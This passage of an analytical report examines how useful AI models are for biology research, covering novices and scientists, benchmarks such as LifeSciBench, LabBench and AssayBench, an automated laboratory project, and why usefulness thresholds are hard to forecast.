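Newer models can probably avoid much of the wrong advice, especially on problems that have a definite answer and that people can solve at a desk. In the cloning task, if everyone who ordered materials had had a workable plan and the 41% success rate at the bench had held, the AI group's overall success rate might have doubled from 16% to about 32%. About two thirds of the group would still have failed. Better models might also help some of the 17 people who never ordered materials to get started, and give better advice during the physical work.

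Newer models can partly make up for poor questions. Evidence from Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that they already handle bad wording better, and a model can prompt the user for a missing detail or a photograph. But it cannot respond to a problem the user has not noticed. A beginner who thinks a contaminated dish looks normal has no reason to ask about it.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but they do not necessarily make people better at spotting the ones that remain. A beginner who has received 20 good answers may be less likely to question the twenty-first. This matters most when a single error can ruin weeks of work.

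The practical skill that models are most likely to help with is perceptual judgment, because people can show them images and perhaps video. Models can also help someone adapt to local conditions if that person takes measurements and reports them. They cannot replace the practice that motor skill requires, but automated laboratories can reduce how much hands-on skill users need (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*).

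If developers keep testing models on questions written by experts, newer models will score higher whether or not they have become better at understanding a confused beginner.

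## How useful AI is to trained scientists and automated laboratories

Trained scientists can question an AI model more precisely than beginners can, and they bring their own tacit knowledge, so a less capable model might be useful to them. But a model that only explains standard techniques adds little to their work.

The evidence about scientists is less direct than the evidence about novices. It comes mainly from tests of models working alone on tasks like those scientists do, and from projects in which a developer connected a model to a laboratory. Neither measures uplift, because neither compares scientists who have AI with similar scientists who don't.

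### Whether a scientist can rely on the answer

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes the company's 99-question test of biological data analysis. In one question, the model must identify which gene researchers had disabled in a set of samples. In another, it must identify which two samples came from the parents of a third. The model can use any method and is graded only on its final answer. Specialists wrote the questions and based each answer on a known fact about the samples rather than a scientist's interpretation of the data. The test can therefore include questions that no expert has solved, provided the question's writer shows that the data contain the answer.

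Another way to get a definite answer is to invent the data. GeneBench, a test of quantitative biology, uses data invented so that only one path through the analysis leads to the correct result. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) extends the test to harder problems in more fields. Invented data make marking more certain, but real data can mislead an analyst in ways the designers did not think of.

Anthropic concludes that current models perform on a par with human experts. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on the questions that at least one expert had solved. Up to five experts tried each question, so the panel's combined score on this set is 100% by definition. A single expert would probably have scored lower, so the model may well match an individual expert. It does not match the best answer from a panel, although a real panel would still have to work out which member was right.

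The 23 questions that no expert solved may not all be beyond experts. If each expert had a 30% chance of solving a question, all five experts who tried it would fail about 17% of the time (0.7<sup>5</sup>). Mythos Preview's success on about 30% of these questions is still impressive, but some of its lead may be due to the experts' bad luck.

The models were also much less consistent on the questions the experts could not solve. Of the solvable questions that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, got right at least once, it got 86% right in at least four of five attempts. On the questions the experts could not solve, that share was 44%, and the model got another 44% right only once or twice. This second set has only 23 questions, so each 44% represents only a handful of problems.

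Consistency matters because a scientist has no answer key. She could ask the model the same question five times and accept any answer that came up at least three times. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of being right, she would accept the correct answer 94% of the time. If the chance were 30%, she would accept it only 16% of the time. Asking repeatedly can therefore make a fairly reliable model more reliable, and disagreement between the answers gives the scientist a reason to be careful. But repetition won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

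### Tasks that resemble a scientist's job

Scientists do more than find answers in data. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) lists conflicting results, difficult experiments and decisions under uncertainty among the things a model must handle to be useful to them. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes the resulting test, which OpenAI built with a company called Tacit Labs. The test has 750 tasks by 173 scientists, each with a doctorate and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. About half of the tasks (53%) come with files, such as images, data tables or DNA sequences.

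The model has one chance to answer each task, with access to the internet. The grader awards points against an average of 25 criteria per task, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life science, did best of the five models that Liu and colleagues tested. It earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. There were 171 tasks that no model passed.

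Neither number directly measures usefulness. The paper prints the marking criteria for one task, in which the model analyzes a sample of cervical cancer and recommends treatments. Naming the recommended targets and drugs earns 22 of the 76 points. A model could miss all 22 and still pass with 54 points (71%), even though the recommendation is what the doctor or drug developer wanted. On another task, an answer could fail but contain a sound analysis that a specialist could finish in an hour.

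The test also allows only one answer per task, whereas in ordinary use a scientist can correct a misunderstanding or ask for more detail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a longer exchange would be more realistic. Models may therefore be more useful to an expert who knows what is missing than a 36.1% pass rate suggests.

A separate group of 453 reviewers judged the tasks, and 98.3% agreed that they reflected realistic work. This is good evidence of content validity, but not of predictive validity. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since its model came first. Even a low pass rate can help a developer's marketing, because it leaves a lot of room for the next model to improve.

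LifeSciBench tests expert judgment, but much of a scientist's week is simpler work. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench tests some of this routine laboratory work, and the company used it in November 2026 to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because scientists do such tasks every day, reliability on them could matter more to many laboratories than occasional success on very hard tasks. But reading an experiment's result correctly is a different skill from deciding what to do about it.

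### Choosing the next experiment

The LabBench test by Gamow Labs measures that decision more directly. The best agents met about two in five of its criteria. Reilly and colleagues report that the five agents met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, but 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

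In one task, the records showed that a compound that kills cells also strongly activated a signaling pathway soon after treatment. Nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths or was just active at the time. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. The researchers then added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from something that only occurs alongside it. Its score rose from 4 to 15 of the 20 criteria.

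Similar hints changed GPT-6 Astra's main decision in all five tasks where the researchers tried them. The hint writers knew the laboratory's answer, which a scientist in the middle of a project would not. But an experienced biologist could easily supply a general rule like the one about causes and bystanders. This suggests that a model could be useful under a scientist's direction well before it can safely run a project on its own. Reilly and colleagues similarly conclude that models know enough to work alongside experts while people keep control of experimental design.

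The scores are uncertain because each agent attempted each of the 20 tasks only once. GPT-6 Astra's 40.8% has a 95% interval of 34% to 48%. Gamow Labs also reworked tasks during development if a model could pass them trivially, so the low scores partly reflect how hard the company chose to make the test. The company offers to produce more such tasks for partners, so it has a commercial reason to show that models still need them. Scores from other biologists given the same records would be a better comparison than 100%, because those biologists would probably not have made all of the laboratory's choices either.

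### How noise limits what any model can predict

A perfect score is also the wrong standard when the correct answer is a noisy measurement. Two runs of the same biological experiment can give noticeably different results, because cells vary and so does the way people and machines handle them. Even a model that understood the biology perfectly could not predict the random part of either result.

*AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 1,920 test items that researchers at the drug company Genentech built from published genetic screens. A genetic screen alters thousands of genes, usually one per cell, and records which changes affect something of interest, such as whether cells survive a drug. Given a description of the screen, the model predicts which 100 genes are most likely to matter and ranks them. Drug researchers make similar lists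 when they decide which genes to follow up.

Genes near the top of the list count more. The gene in position i has a weight of 1 / log<sub>2</sub>(i + 1), so first place has a weight of 1, third place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.15. Adding up the weighted results and dividing by the total for the best possible list gives a score n. The researchers then correct for luck:

adjusted score = (n − r) / (1 − r)

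Here r is the average score of a random list. A random list therefore has an adjusted score of about 0, and a perfect list has an adjusted score of 1.

| Method | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| Most similar earlier screen, chosen with hindsight | 0.292 |
| Several language models combined | 0.163 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.147 |
| Genes that mattered most often in earlier screens of the same type | 0.133 |
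| Biomni, a biomedical AI agent | 0.108 |
| Prediction model trained on AssayBench data | 0.057 |
| C2S-Scale, a language model trained on gene activity in single cells | 0.036 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the best single model, scored 0.157 on a scale that ends at 1, but even repeating an experiment would not earn a perfect score. To find a more realistic ceiling, De Brouwer and colleagues took 32 screens that appeared to be repeats of one another and used the top genes from one run to predict the other. The repeats scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro did on the same screens. The model's result is therefore much better than 0.157 suggests, though still well below what a repeat would achieve.

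The true ceiling is probably higher than the one estimated from repeats, because the run used as the prediction is noisy too. For example, if two runs of an experiment have a correlation of 0.5 and their errors are independent, a model that knew the true effects would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with either run. The AssayBench score isn't a correlation, but the same reasoning applies. De Brouwer and colleagues also used the screens' descriptions to infer which ones were repeats, and any mistaken pairs would make the ceiling look lower than it is.

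A working scientist may care more about the comparison with past screens. Ranking genes by how often they had mattered in those screens scored 0.133, not far below Gemini 3 Pro. On a cruder measure that ignores the order of the list, both scored about 22%. Much of the ranking's success came from screens of cell growth and survival, where the same essential genes recur. A laboratory that already knows those genes would gain less from the model than its score implies.

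Some of the models' success may also come from memorization. Gemini 3 Pro did better on screens from more highly cited papers, which are more likely to be in its training data. Language models' performance also dropped more than the trained prediction model's on 19 screens published after September 2025. The language models still did best on those screens, so memorization is unlikely to explain all of their success.

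### Specialized biological models

Specialized models learn from biological measurements, such as gene activity or protein structures. On AssayBench, neither C2S-Scale nor the trained prediction model came close to the simple count of genes, which anyone could compile from published results. Training a complex model on a great deal of biological data therefore does not guarantee that it will be a better guide than such a count.

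This is weaker evidence against specialized models than it appears. The version of C2S-Scale tested was small, and a general model of similar size, Qwen3.5-2B, did slightly worse (0.028), so size may explain more of the gap than specialization does. AssayBench could not be used to test many other models of gene activity, because it describes its experiments in words and those models need structured data. They may still be useful for the narrower predictions their developers built them to make.

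Specialized models look more useful in protein design. A protein's sequence of chemical building blocks affects the shape it folds into, which affects what it can do. Researchers use specialized models to propose shapes and sequences for new proteins. OpenAI reports in *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models can now do both with only reasoning and code, and that an internal model matched or beat specialized ones on many of the tasks.

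The laboratory results are harder to credit to one model. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to attach to five medically relevant targets. A specialized model then proposed the sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates designed by this combination of models (10.9%) attached to their target. An earlier study of RFdiffusion, a specialized model, reported higher success rates, although such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and define success.

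In a second experiment, which used known protein shapes, GPT-6.2 proposed the sequences itself. The success rate ranged from 75 of 88 designs for one target to 8 of 59 for another, so a scientist who knew only the average would have had little idea what to expect for a new target. All these figures come from a preprint by OpenAI and its research partner Onava, and the preprint has not yet been peer-reviewed.

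General models are most likely to help here by being easier to use than specialized ones. Each specialized model accepts only certain kinds of input, and combining several takes expertise. OpenAI's researchers could switch a general model between tasks by changing the prompt. That could help a biologist who has never used the specialized software a great deal, though a protein design group that uses it every day might gain very little.

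### Why feedback is slow

The protein designers had to make the proteins to learn whether their ideas worked. This dependence on experiments also makes it hard to test whether a model has good ideas. A benchmark can compare a model's hypothesis with the one a scientist chose, but the scientist may have been wrong.

OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by using unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of Bio-Probe, an internal test built on 21 such results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the results already exist but are not public, the model cannot have memorized them and the researchers do not have to wait for new ones.

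The drawback is that there are only 21 results. If each settled one yes-or-no hypothesis, guessing by coin toss would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time, so a model would need to score much higher than 14 to show real foresight. Seven academics also cover only a small part of biology. Scientists had already thought the hypotheses worth testing, so the test gives little evidence about whether a model can think of good ones itself.

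Slow experiments also limit how much time a model can save. If desk work takes a share f of a project and AI makes it s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose that desk work takes 40% of a project. Making it 10 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of about 1.6, and even instant desk work would raise that only to 1.67. If every experimental round takes equally long, a model that cut the number of rounds from five to two without speeding up the desk work would save just as much time as the tenfold speedup. Choosing experiments well can therefore matter more than working quickly. On LabBench, Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 35 minutes per task and GPT-6 Astra took 5, for almost the same score, but that half-hour difference hardly matters if the next experiment takes three weeks.

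A large improvement in one step may have only a small effect on a project. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that, in laboratory experiments, GPT-5 made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. This could be valuable where cloning often fails or yields too little DNA, but a laboratory whose usual procedure already produces enough would not finish its project any sooner.

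### GPT-5 and the automated laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks tried to speed up the experiments as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply with cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery from cells without growing the cells. The mixtures have many interacting ingredients, so the best combination is hard to guess.

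The project ran in a loop:

1. GPT-5 designed a set of mixtures.
2. Software checked that the designs made sense and that the equipment could carry them out.
3. Robots mixed the ingredients and measured the results.
4. GPT-5 analyzed the data and designed the next set.

Over six rounds and six months, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost of making the test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, which researchers at Northwestern University published in August 2025. The yield was 27% higher, at 3.04 grams per liter compared with 2.39.

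The cost per gram is the cost per liter divided by the yield in grams per liter. If the published costs and yields describe the same mixtures, the cost per liter fell about 23%, from about $1,670 to about $1,280, so cheaper mixtures and higher yields contributed about equally to the saving per gram. Reagents accounted for $34 of the $276 saved per gram, and other costs accounted for the rest.

These figures show that the whole system worked, but not how much GPT-5 contributed. The previous record came from another laboratory, so some of the difference may come from better ingredients, different equipment or lower prices. The information given to the model can also change during a project. Suppose a laboratory gives the model newly published papers and switches to a better cell extract in the same round, and the yield then rises by 20%. The extract, the papers or the model's reasoning could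 explain the improvement. To separate these effects, the laboratory would have to test the old recipe with the new extract and the new recipe with the old extract, and run the model with and without the papers.

The number of experiments may also explain part of the result. If only one in 10,000 random mixtures beat the record, a laboratory that tested 36,000 of them would have about a 97% chance of finding one. GPT-5 surely did better than random guessing, but a fair test would give the same robots, ingredients and number of reactions to an ordinary optimization program or a team of scientists. The Decoder notes that earlier attempts with machine learning brought only small improvements, but unless those attempts had similar resources, they do not show how much GPT-5 contributed.

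Testing so many mixtures also creates a problem with noise. If all 36,000 were equally good and each was measured once with normally distributed errors, the best would appear to be about four standard deviations above average. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the highest-scoring mixtures again, which is easy in an automated laboratory.

### Whether automation lowers the threshold

Robots remove most of the manual work that many novices failed at in the 2025 trial. They also let a laboratory test many more ideas, so each idea can be less likely to work. If each proposal has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n proposals succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The table shows the value of p needed for a 90% chance of at least one success.

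| Proposals the laboratory can test | Success rate each proposal needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% |

The same model could therefore be useful in one laboratory and useless in another. A success rate of 10.9%, the average in OpenAI's first protein experiment, would be disappointing for a scientist who could make only one protein but very good for one who could make a hundred. In practice the required rates are somewhat higher than those in the table, because proposals from one model tend to share mistakes and so fail together.

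This advantage depends on the experiment being quick and cheap, with a result that a machine can measure. Cell-free protein synthesis meets these conditions. Many experiments do not, such as those in which researchers follow cells for weeks or judge an ambiguous image. In those cases the laboratory can test only a few ideas, so it needs to choose well between experiments, an ability that agents lacked on LabBench. Automation probably lowers the usefulness threshold a great deal for problems that a laboratory can solve by trying thousands of variations, and much less for other problems.

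In the Ginkgo project, people still prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials, and the loop depended on a laboratory that specialists had already built. A beginner with a chatbot does not have such a laboratory, so the result is stronger evidence of what a well-equipped company can do with AI than of what an individual can do.

Developers have begun to test whether a model could run more of the process itself. According to Turner, Sequitur Research gave GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without guidance once the run began. A simulation can show whether a model keeps track of a long plan, but it includes only the failures its designers anticipated. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for a concerning result.

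## The argument that biology thresholds cannot be anticipated

Several writers doubt that anyone can say in advance how capable a model must be before it changes what people achieve in biology. None of them appears to give the whole argument in one place, but their separate claims fit together. The following is a reconstruction, with five premises:

1. Real biological work has many steps, and most of them must succeed.
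2. The step that limits success differs between tasks, users and laboratories, and people often find it only by trying.
3. Tests cover some of the steps and miss others.
4. Overall success rises unevenly as the individual steps improve.
5. Few studies have measured both a model's scores and the results people get with it.

The conclusion is that benchmark scores cannot fix in advance the point at which usefulness begins.

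### Who holds this view and who rejects it

Olvera states the first premise most clearly. If seven steps each have a 50% chance of working, the chance of completing all of them is less than 1%, so she argues that help with some steps isn't enough while many others remain difficult. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early research on misuse in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and called for analysis of the whole chain of steps. They knew of no empirical study that linked getting information from a model to success at any later step. The 2025 laboratory trial has since begun to test that link.

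Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* comes close to the second premise in saying that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that AI's effect on them is even harder to know. Two works on AI in general raise similar doubts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the capabilities of general-purpose AI are difficult to measure and predict reliably, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) says benchmarks are poorly suited to early warning.

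Other writers think these thresholds can be anticipated. *The AI revolution in biology*, a LessWrong post, argues that people can already map the capabilities that AI will bring to biology, so they could prepare regulation before those capabilities arrive. *AI and Biological Risk* gives median dates for when general-purpose models will cross several capability thresholds. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* concedes that biology is not mathematics, but argues that experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would master their fields.

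The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Someone can list what AI will eventually do in biology without knowing how good a model must be before a particular laboratory notices the difference. A forecaster can also give a median date while considering a wide range of dates plausible.

### How the steps multiply

The chances of success at each step multiply, as in the earlier example of a novice who designs an experiment and then carries it out. If a project has n independent steps, each with reliability q, the chance of finishing is P = q<sup>n</sup>.

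| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To finish a project half the time, a person needs a reliability of 0.87 on each step if the project has five steps, 0.93 if it has ten and 0.97 if it has twenty. In a ten-step project, raising reliability from zero to 0.8 increases the chance of finishing to only 11%, and raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds the other 89 percentage points. Someone who counted only finished projects would see little progress for a long time and then a great deal.

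The multiplication also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose researchers estimate the reliability of each of ten steps at 0.90, but the true figure could be 0.05 higher or lower for all of them. The chance of finishing all ten steps could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the range would typically be about 29% to 42%.

One weak step can hide improvement in all the others. If one of ten steps succeeds only 10% of the time, raising the success rate of the other nine from 90% to 99% lifts the chance of completing all ten from 4% to 9%. Raising the weak step to 90% as well then lifts it from 9% to 82%. A robot, a training course or an experienced colleague could cause that jump without any change in the model.

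Anyone who knew the reliability of every step could calculate the chance of finishing, however steep the curve. The fourth premise therefore makes prediction harder only when estimates of the steps' reliability are poor.

### A jump that average progress partly predicted

The best illustration of uneven progress comes from computer security, where researchers can count the steps an AI agent completes. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The last column of the table below is a rough calculation from the average number of steps completed. It assumes that every step is equally hard and that a run ends at the first failure.

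| Model | Average steps completed | Runs completed | Completion rate implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 | 46% |

The average number of steps completed had been rising for months, even though completed runs seem to appear suddenly. The calculation would have predicted about four complete runs from the first three models, which had none, and about nine from the last two, which had eight. It would have given a warning somewhat early, probably because some of the later steps are harder than average.

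GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had the same average but different completion rates. With ten runs each, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview recorded only three complete runs out of ten. The results also depend on how much computation the agent may use, so a model that never finishes under one limit might finish under a higher one.

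Biology has few records of this kind. The nearest equivalent is the 2025 trial's results for 22 steps, but these come from one set of models at one time, so they cannot show how completion changes as models improve.

### Finding the limiting step

People who know biology well disagree about what limits it. Olvera emphasizes manual skill and experience. *Research planner for biology* attributes the limits to poor planning and troubleshooting, because a fast robot doesn't help if the experiment has a critical flaw. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, attributes them to instruments, because none can follow many features of a living cell at high speed without killing it. Each could be right about a different kind of work.

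The limiting step can also move when AI removes an earlier one. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the survey covered other fields as well as biology.

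The limiting step may not be obvious even after an experiment. In the 2025 trial, many cloning failures looked like poor lab work until Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations.

Software records everything an agent does, but the reason for a failure can still be unclear. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find the causes of a disease in invented patient data. One early step is to construct a measure of the disease from the data. The agents received no credit for this step in 416 of 540 attempts (77%). In 154 of those attempts, they had not put a result in the required place. In the other 262, the result could have been invalid, too weakly related to the disease, or no better than a simple baseline. A developer who saw only scores of zero would not know whether to improve the agent's skill in biology or its handling of files.

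This premise therefore has good support. But even if researchers can learn some things "only by trying," watching people attempt one task helps them predict results on similar tasks. For example, anyone planning another cloning exercise now knows to check the choice of pieces before blaming technique.

### What the tests leave out

Anterola and colleagues find that existing tests of misuse risk focus on the stages where information is the main barrier. There are no agreed tests for the later stages, where the barriers are mostly physical or practical.

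Untested steps can affect a project's chance of success more than all the steps a test covers. Suppose a test covers eight steps of a ten-step project and correctly measures a reliability of 0.95 for each. The chance of completing those eight is 66%. If the two untested steps each have a reliability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, the chance of finishing the project is between 6% and 54%. A more precise test of the first eight steps would hardly narrow that range.

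By the same arithmetic, a low score can be more informative than a high one, as Ho and Berg argued. If the tested steps together succeed only 5% of the time, the whole project can succeed at most 5% of the time. This limit holds only if the tested steps are necessary and the user has no better source of help with them.

If developers tested more steps separately, they would still miss flaws that carry over from one step to the next, as the 2025 trial did, because each test would start with clean inputs. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher describes a suite of this kind, in which each test should measure one specific capability. Merging all the scores into one number does not help either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this for a large set of general benchmarks, and acknowledges that the resulting scale may not represent real-world capability,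 partly because it inherits the limits of the tests.

Some obstacles come from the organization around the work rather than from any step in it. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that work in an organization has its own difficulty, which comes from how people divide, coordinate and govern the work and judge the results. Its review finds that AI benchmarks' coverage of these conditions is limited and uneven. In a biology laboratory, an AI-designed experiment might wait a month for an approval or for time on a shared instrument, and that delay would make the model less useful without affecting its benchmark scores.

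### Retries and other ways around a weak step

The simple chain assumes that each step gets one attempt. Retries help in the same way as testing many proposals in an automated laboratory. If a step has a 50% chance of working, four independent attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. This gain compounds across steps, so a project with ten such steps has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing with one attempt per step, but a 52% chance with four.

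That improvement depends on noticing each failure when it happens. If a person discovers a failure only at the end and has to start again, four attempts at the whole project raise the chance of success only from 0.1% to 0.4%. The number of retries therefore matters less than having a quick and reliable check after each step.

*GENIUS* (2025), an AI system that sets up and runs scientific simulations, shows how much retries can help when a computer checks the work. The system completed 42 of 295 tasks (14%) on the first attempt and another 193 after automated error handling, for a total of 80%. A benchmark that allowed only one attempt would have greatly understated what the system could do.

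The success rate in *GENIUS* also approached a ceiling as attempts continued, because retries do not fix every kind of failure. If there is a 30% chance that a plan could never work, the chance of success is at most 70%, no matter how many times someone tries to carry it out. Retries could not help the participants in the 2025 trial who kept using the wrong DNA pieces.

People can also try another method. If either of two independent methods would be enough and each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51%. Anterola and colleagues point out that simply multiplying probabilities gives too low a chance of success when such alternatives exist, so a calculation like Olvera's may understate the risk of misuse.

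A user can also give a step the model does badly to someone else. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, models a worker who decides step by step whether to use AI. Under one simple rule it analyzes, the worker lets AI run several steps in a row as long as the whole run has at least a 50% chance of success. When the next step alone falls below 50%, the worker handles it separately, by hand or with AI, whichever is cheaper. A model that fails at one of a task's ten steps could be very useful to a scientist who can do that step well but of little use to a novice who can't.

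### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying separate success rates also assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, which was not true in the 2025 trial. Across both groups, 9 people completed all three core tasks, but only about 4 would have if success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production. People who did well at one difficult task probably had more skill, patience or time for the other.

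This kind of link raises the chance of finishing. Suppose that half of users have a 99% chance of completing each of ten steps and the other half have an 81% chance. The average is 90%, which would give a 35% chance of finishing all ten steps if everyone were alike. But the more reliable users finish 90% of the time and the others 12%, so 51% finish overall. An estimate based only on the average for each step would underestimate the number of people who succeed.

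Shared causes of failure can also make results worse. *GraphFlow* (2026) examines clinical software in which 97% of calls to outside systems succeed. If failures were independent, five calls in a row would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten calls about 74%. The paper warns that real rates could be lower, because one fault may cause several failures, or higher, because retries and human staff prevent some failures.

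The premise that most steps must succeed is roughly right, but multiplying benchmark scores does not produce a trustworthy forecast. To make one, researchers need the success rate at each step among people who have reached that step.

### Whether usefulness has a starting point

The argument assumes that usefulness begins at a particular point. It may instead grow gradually, in which case the threshold depends on how much usefulness someone chooses to require. In the ten-step example, a laboratory that wants a 20% chance of finishing needs a reliability of 0.85 per step, while one that wants a 60% chance needs 0.95. The two laboratories would give different thresholds for the same model and project, and both be right.

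A model can also be useful without finishing a task, which makes the growth even more gradual. Biomni, the biomedical agent that did worse than a simple count of genes on AssayBench, analyzed 458 files from wearable sensors in less than an hour, according to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*. Researchers estimated that the same work would take a person about 60 hours. Another system, Robin, read 551 papers in half an hour and suggested possible treatments for a cause of blindness. Human researchers tested several of its suggestions, and two improved the relevant function in cells. Such help could save a research group weeks, even though the cell results do not show that either treatment would preserve anyone's sight.

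It may therefore be more practical to ask how much AI speeds up each kind of task, since researchers could answer that without first deciding when AI becomes useful to biology as a whole. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) asks which tasks AI like today's will make 10 or 100 times faster, and suggests that designing novel experiments and understanding concepts may speed up only a bit.

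Gradual growth also limits how wrong a forecast can be. When errors are rare, the chance of finishing is approximately

P ≈ e<sup>−nε</sup>

where ε is the chance of an error at each step. Doubling the number of steps has the same effect as doubling the error rate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better models halve the error rate every year, starting from 20%. The chance of finishing a ten-step project would be 11% at the start, then 35%, 60%, 78% and 88% in the following years. For a twenty-step project it would be 1%, 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%, which is close to the same series a year later. A forecaster who was wrong about the number of steps by a factor of two would be wrong about the date by only about a year.

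The calculation fails if models cannot improve one of the steps. A person with a 10% chance of carrying out some physical procedure will finish at most 10% of the time, however good the model's advice. The timing then depends on when something other than the model changes. Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation and better design tools to weaken physical barriers, so they treat the barriers' protection as temporary.

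AI can suddenly become useful even when its performance on each step of a project improves smoothly. A company might ignore a tool that finishes 40% of projects and adopt it everywhere at 60%, because at that rate it becomes cheaper than the old method. The threshold would then depend on the company's costs, which no biology test measures.

### The comparison with coding and mathematics

AI has changed programming and mathematics faster than laboratory biology, plausibly because code and proofs can be checked quickly. A programmer can run tests in minutes, and software can check a formal proof against fixed rules. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* notes that biological processes themselves take hours to days, so biologists cannot expect all the speed gains that cheaper equipment brought to electronics.

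Quick checking lowers the ability a model needs. Suppose that a person takes time d to prepare an attempt at a task, that anyone's attempt takes time c to check, and that the person's attempts succeed with probability h. The person needs (c + d)/h on average to get a success. If a model prepares attempts instantly and they succeed with probability q, it needs c/q. The model is faster when

q > h × c / (c + d)

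The same reliability could be ample in one field and inadequate in another. If a programmer needs 55 minutes to write a piece of code and 5 minutes to test it, and gets it right 90% of the time, a model saves time when its code works more than about 8% of the time. If a biologist needs a day to design an experiment and two weeks to run it, and the designs work half the time, a model saves time only when its designs work more than 47% of the time, which is almost as often as the biologist's. Both thresholds assume that attempts are independent and that checking catches every mistake.

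The point at which AI becomes useful for programming has been harder to predict than one might expect, given that quick checks let researchers collect thousands of results instead of dozens. METR estimates the length of programming task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Kwa, one of the method's main authors, says in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that the error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

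A better estimate would still leave out part of the work. Lee points out that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas a real job depends on other people and on goals that change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which an AI agent wrote code that passed its tests, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

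Specialists have also misjudged the usefulness of AI for programming and AI research. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. According to the commentary, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR had more data on programming than anyone has on laboratory biology, so more data may narrow forecasts without preventing surprises.

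The contrast between biology and other fields also fails because some biology is quick to check. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots could test thousands of mixtures in a round, and an analysis of existing data may need no new experiment. Checking takes time outside biology too. In the survey Hall describes, 89% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The relevant difference is how long a particular task takes to check, which varies within biology as well as between fields.

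### Few scores with matching results

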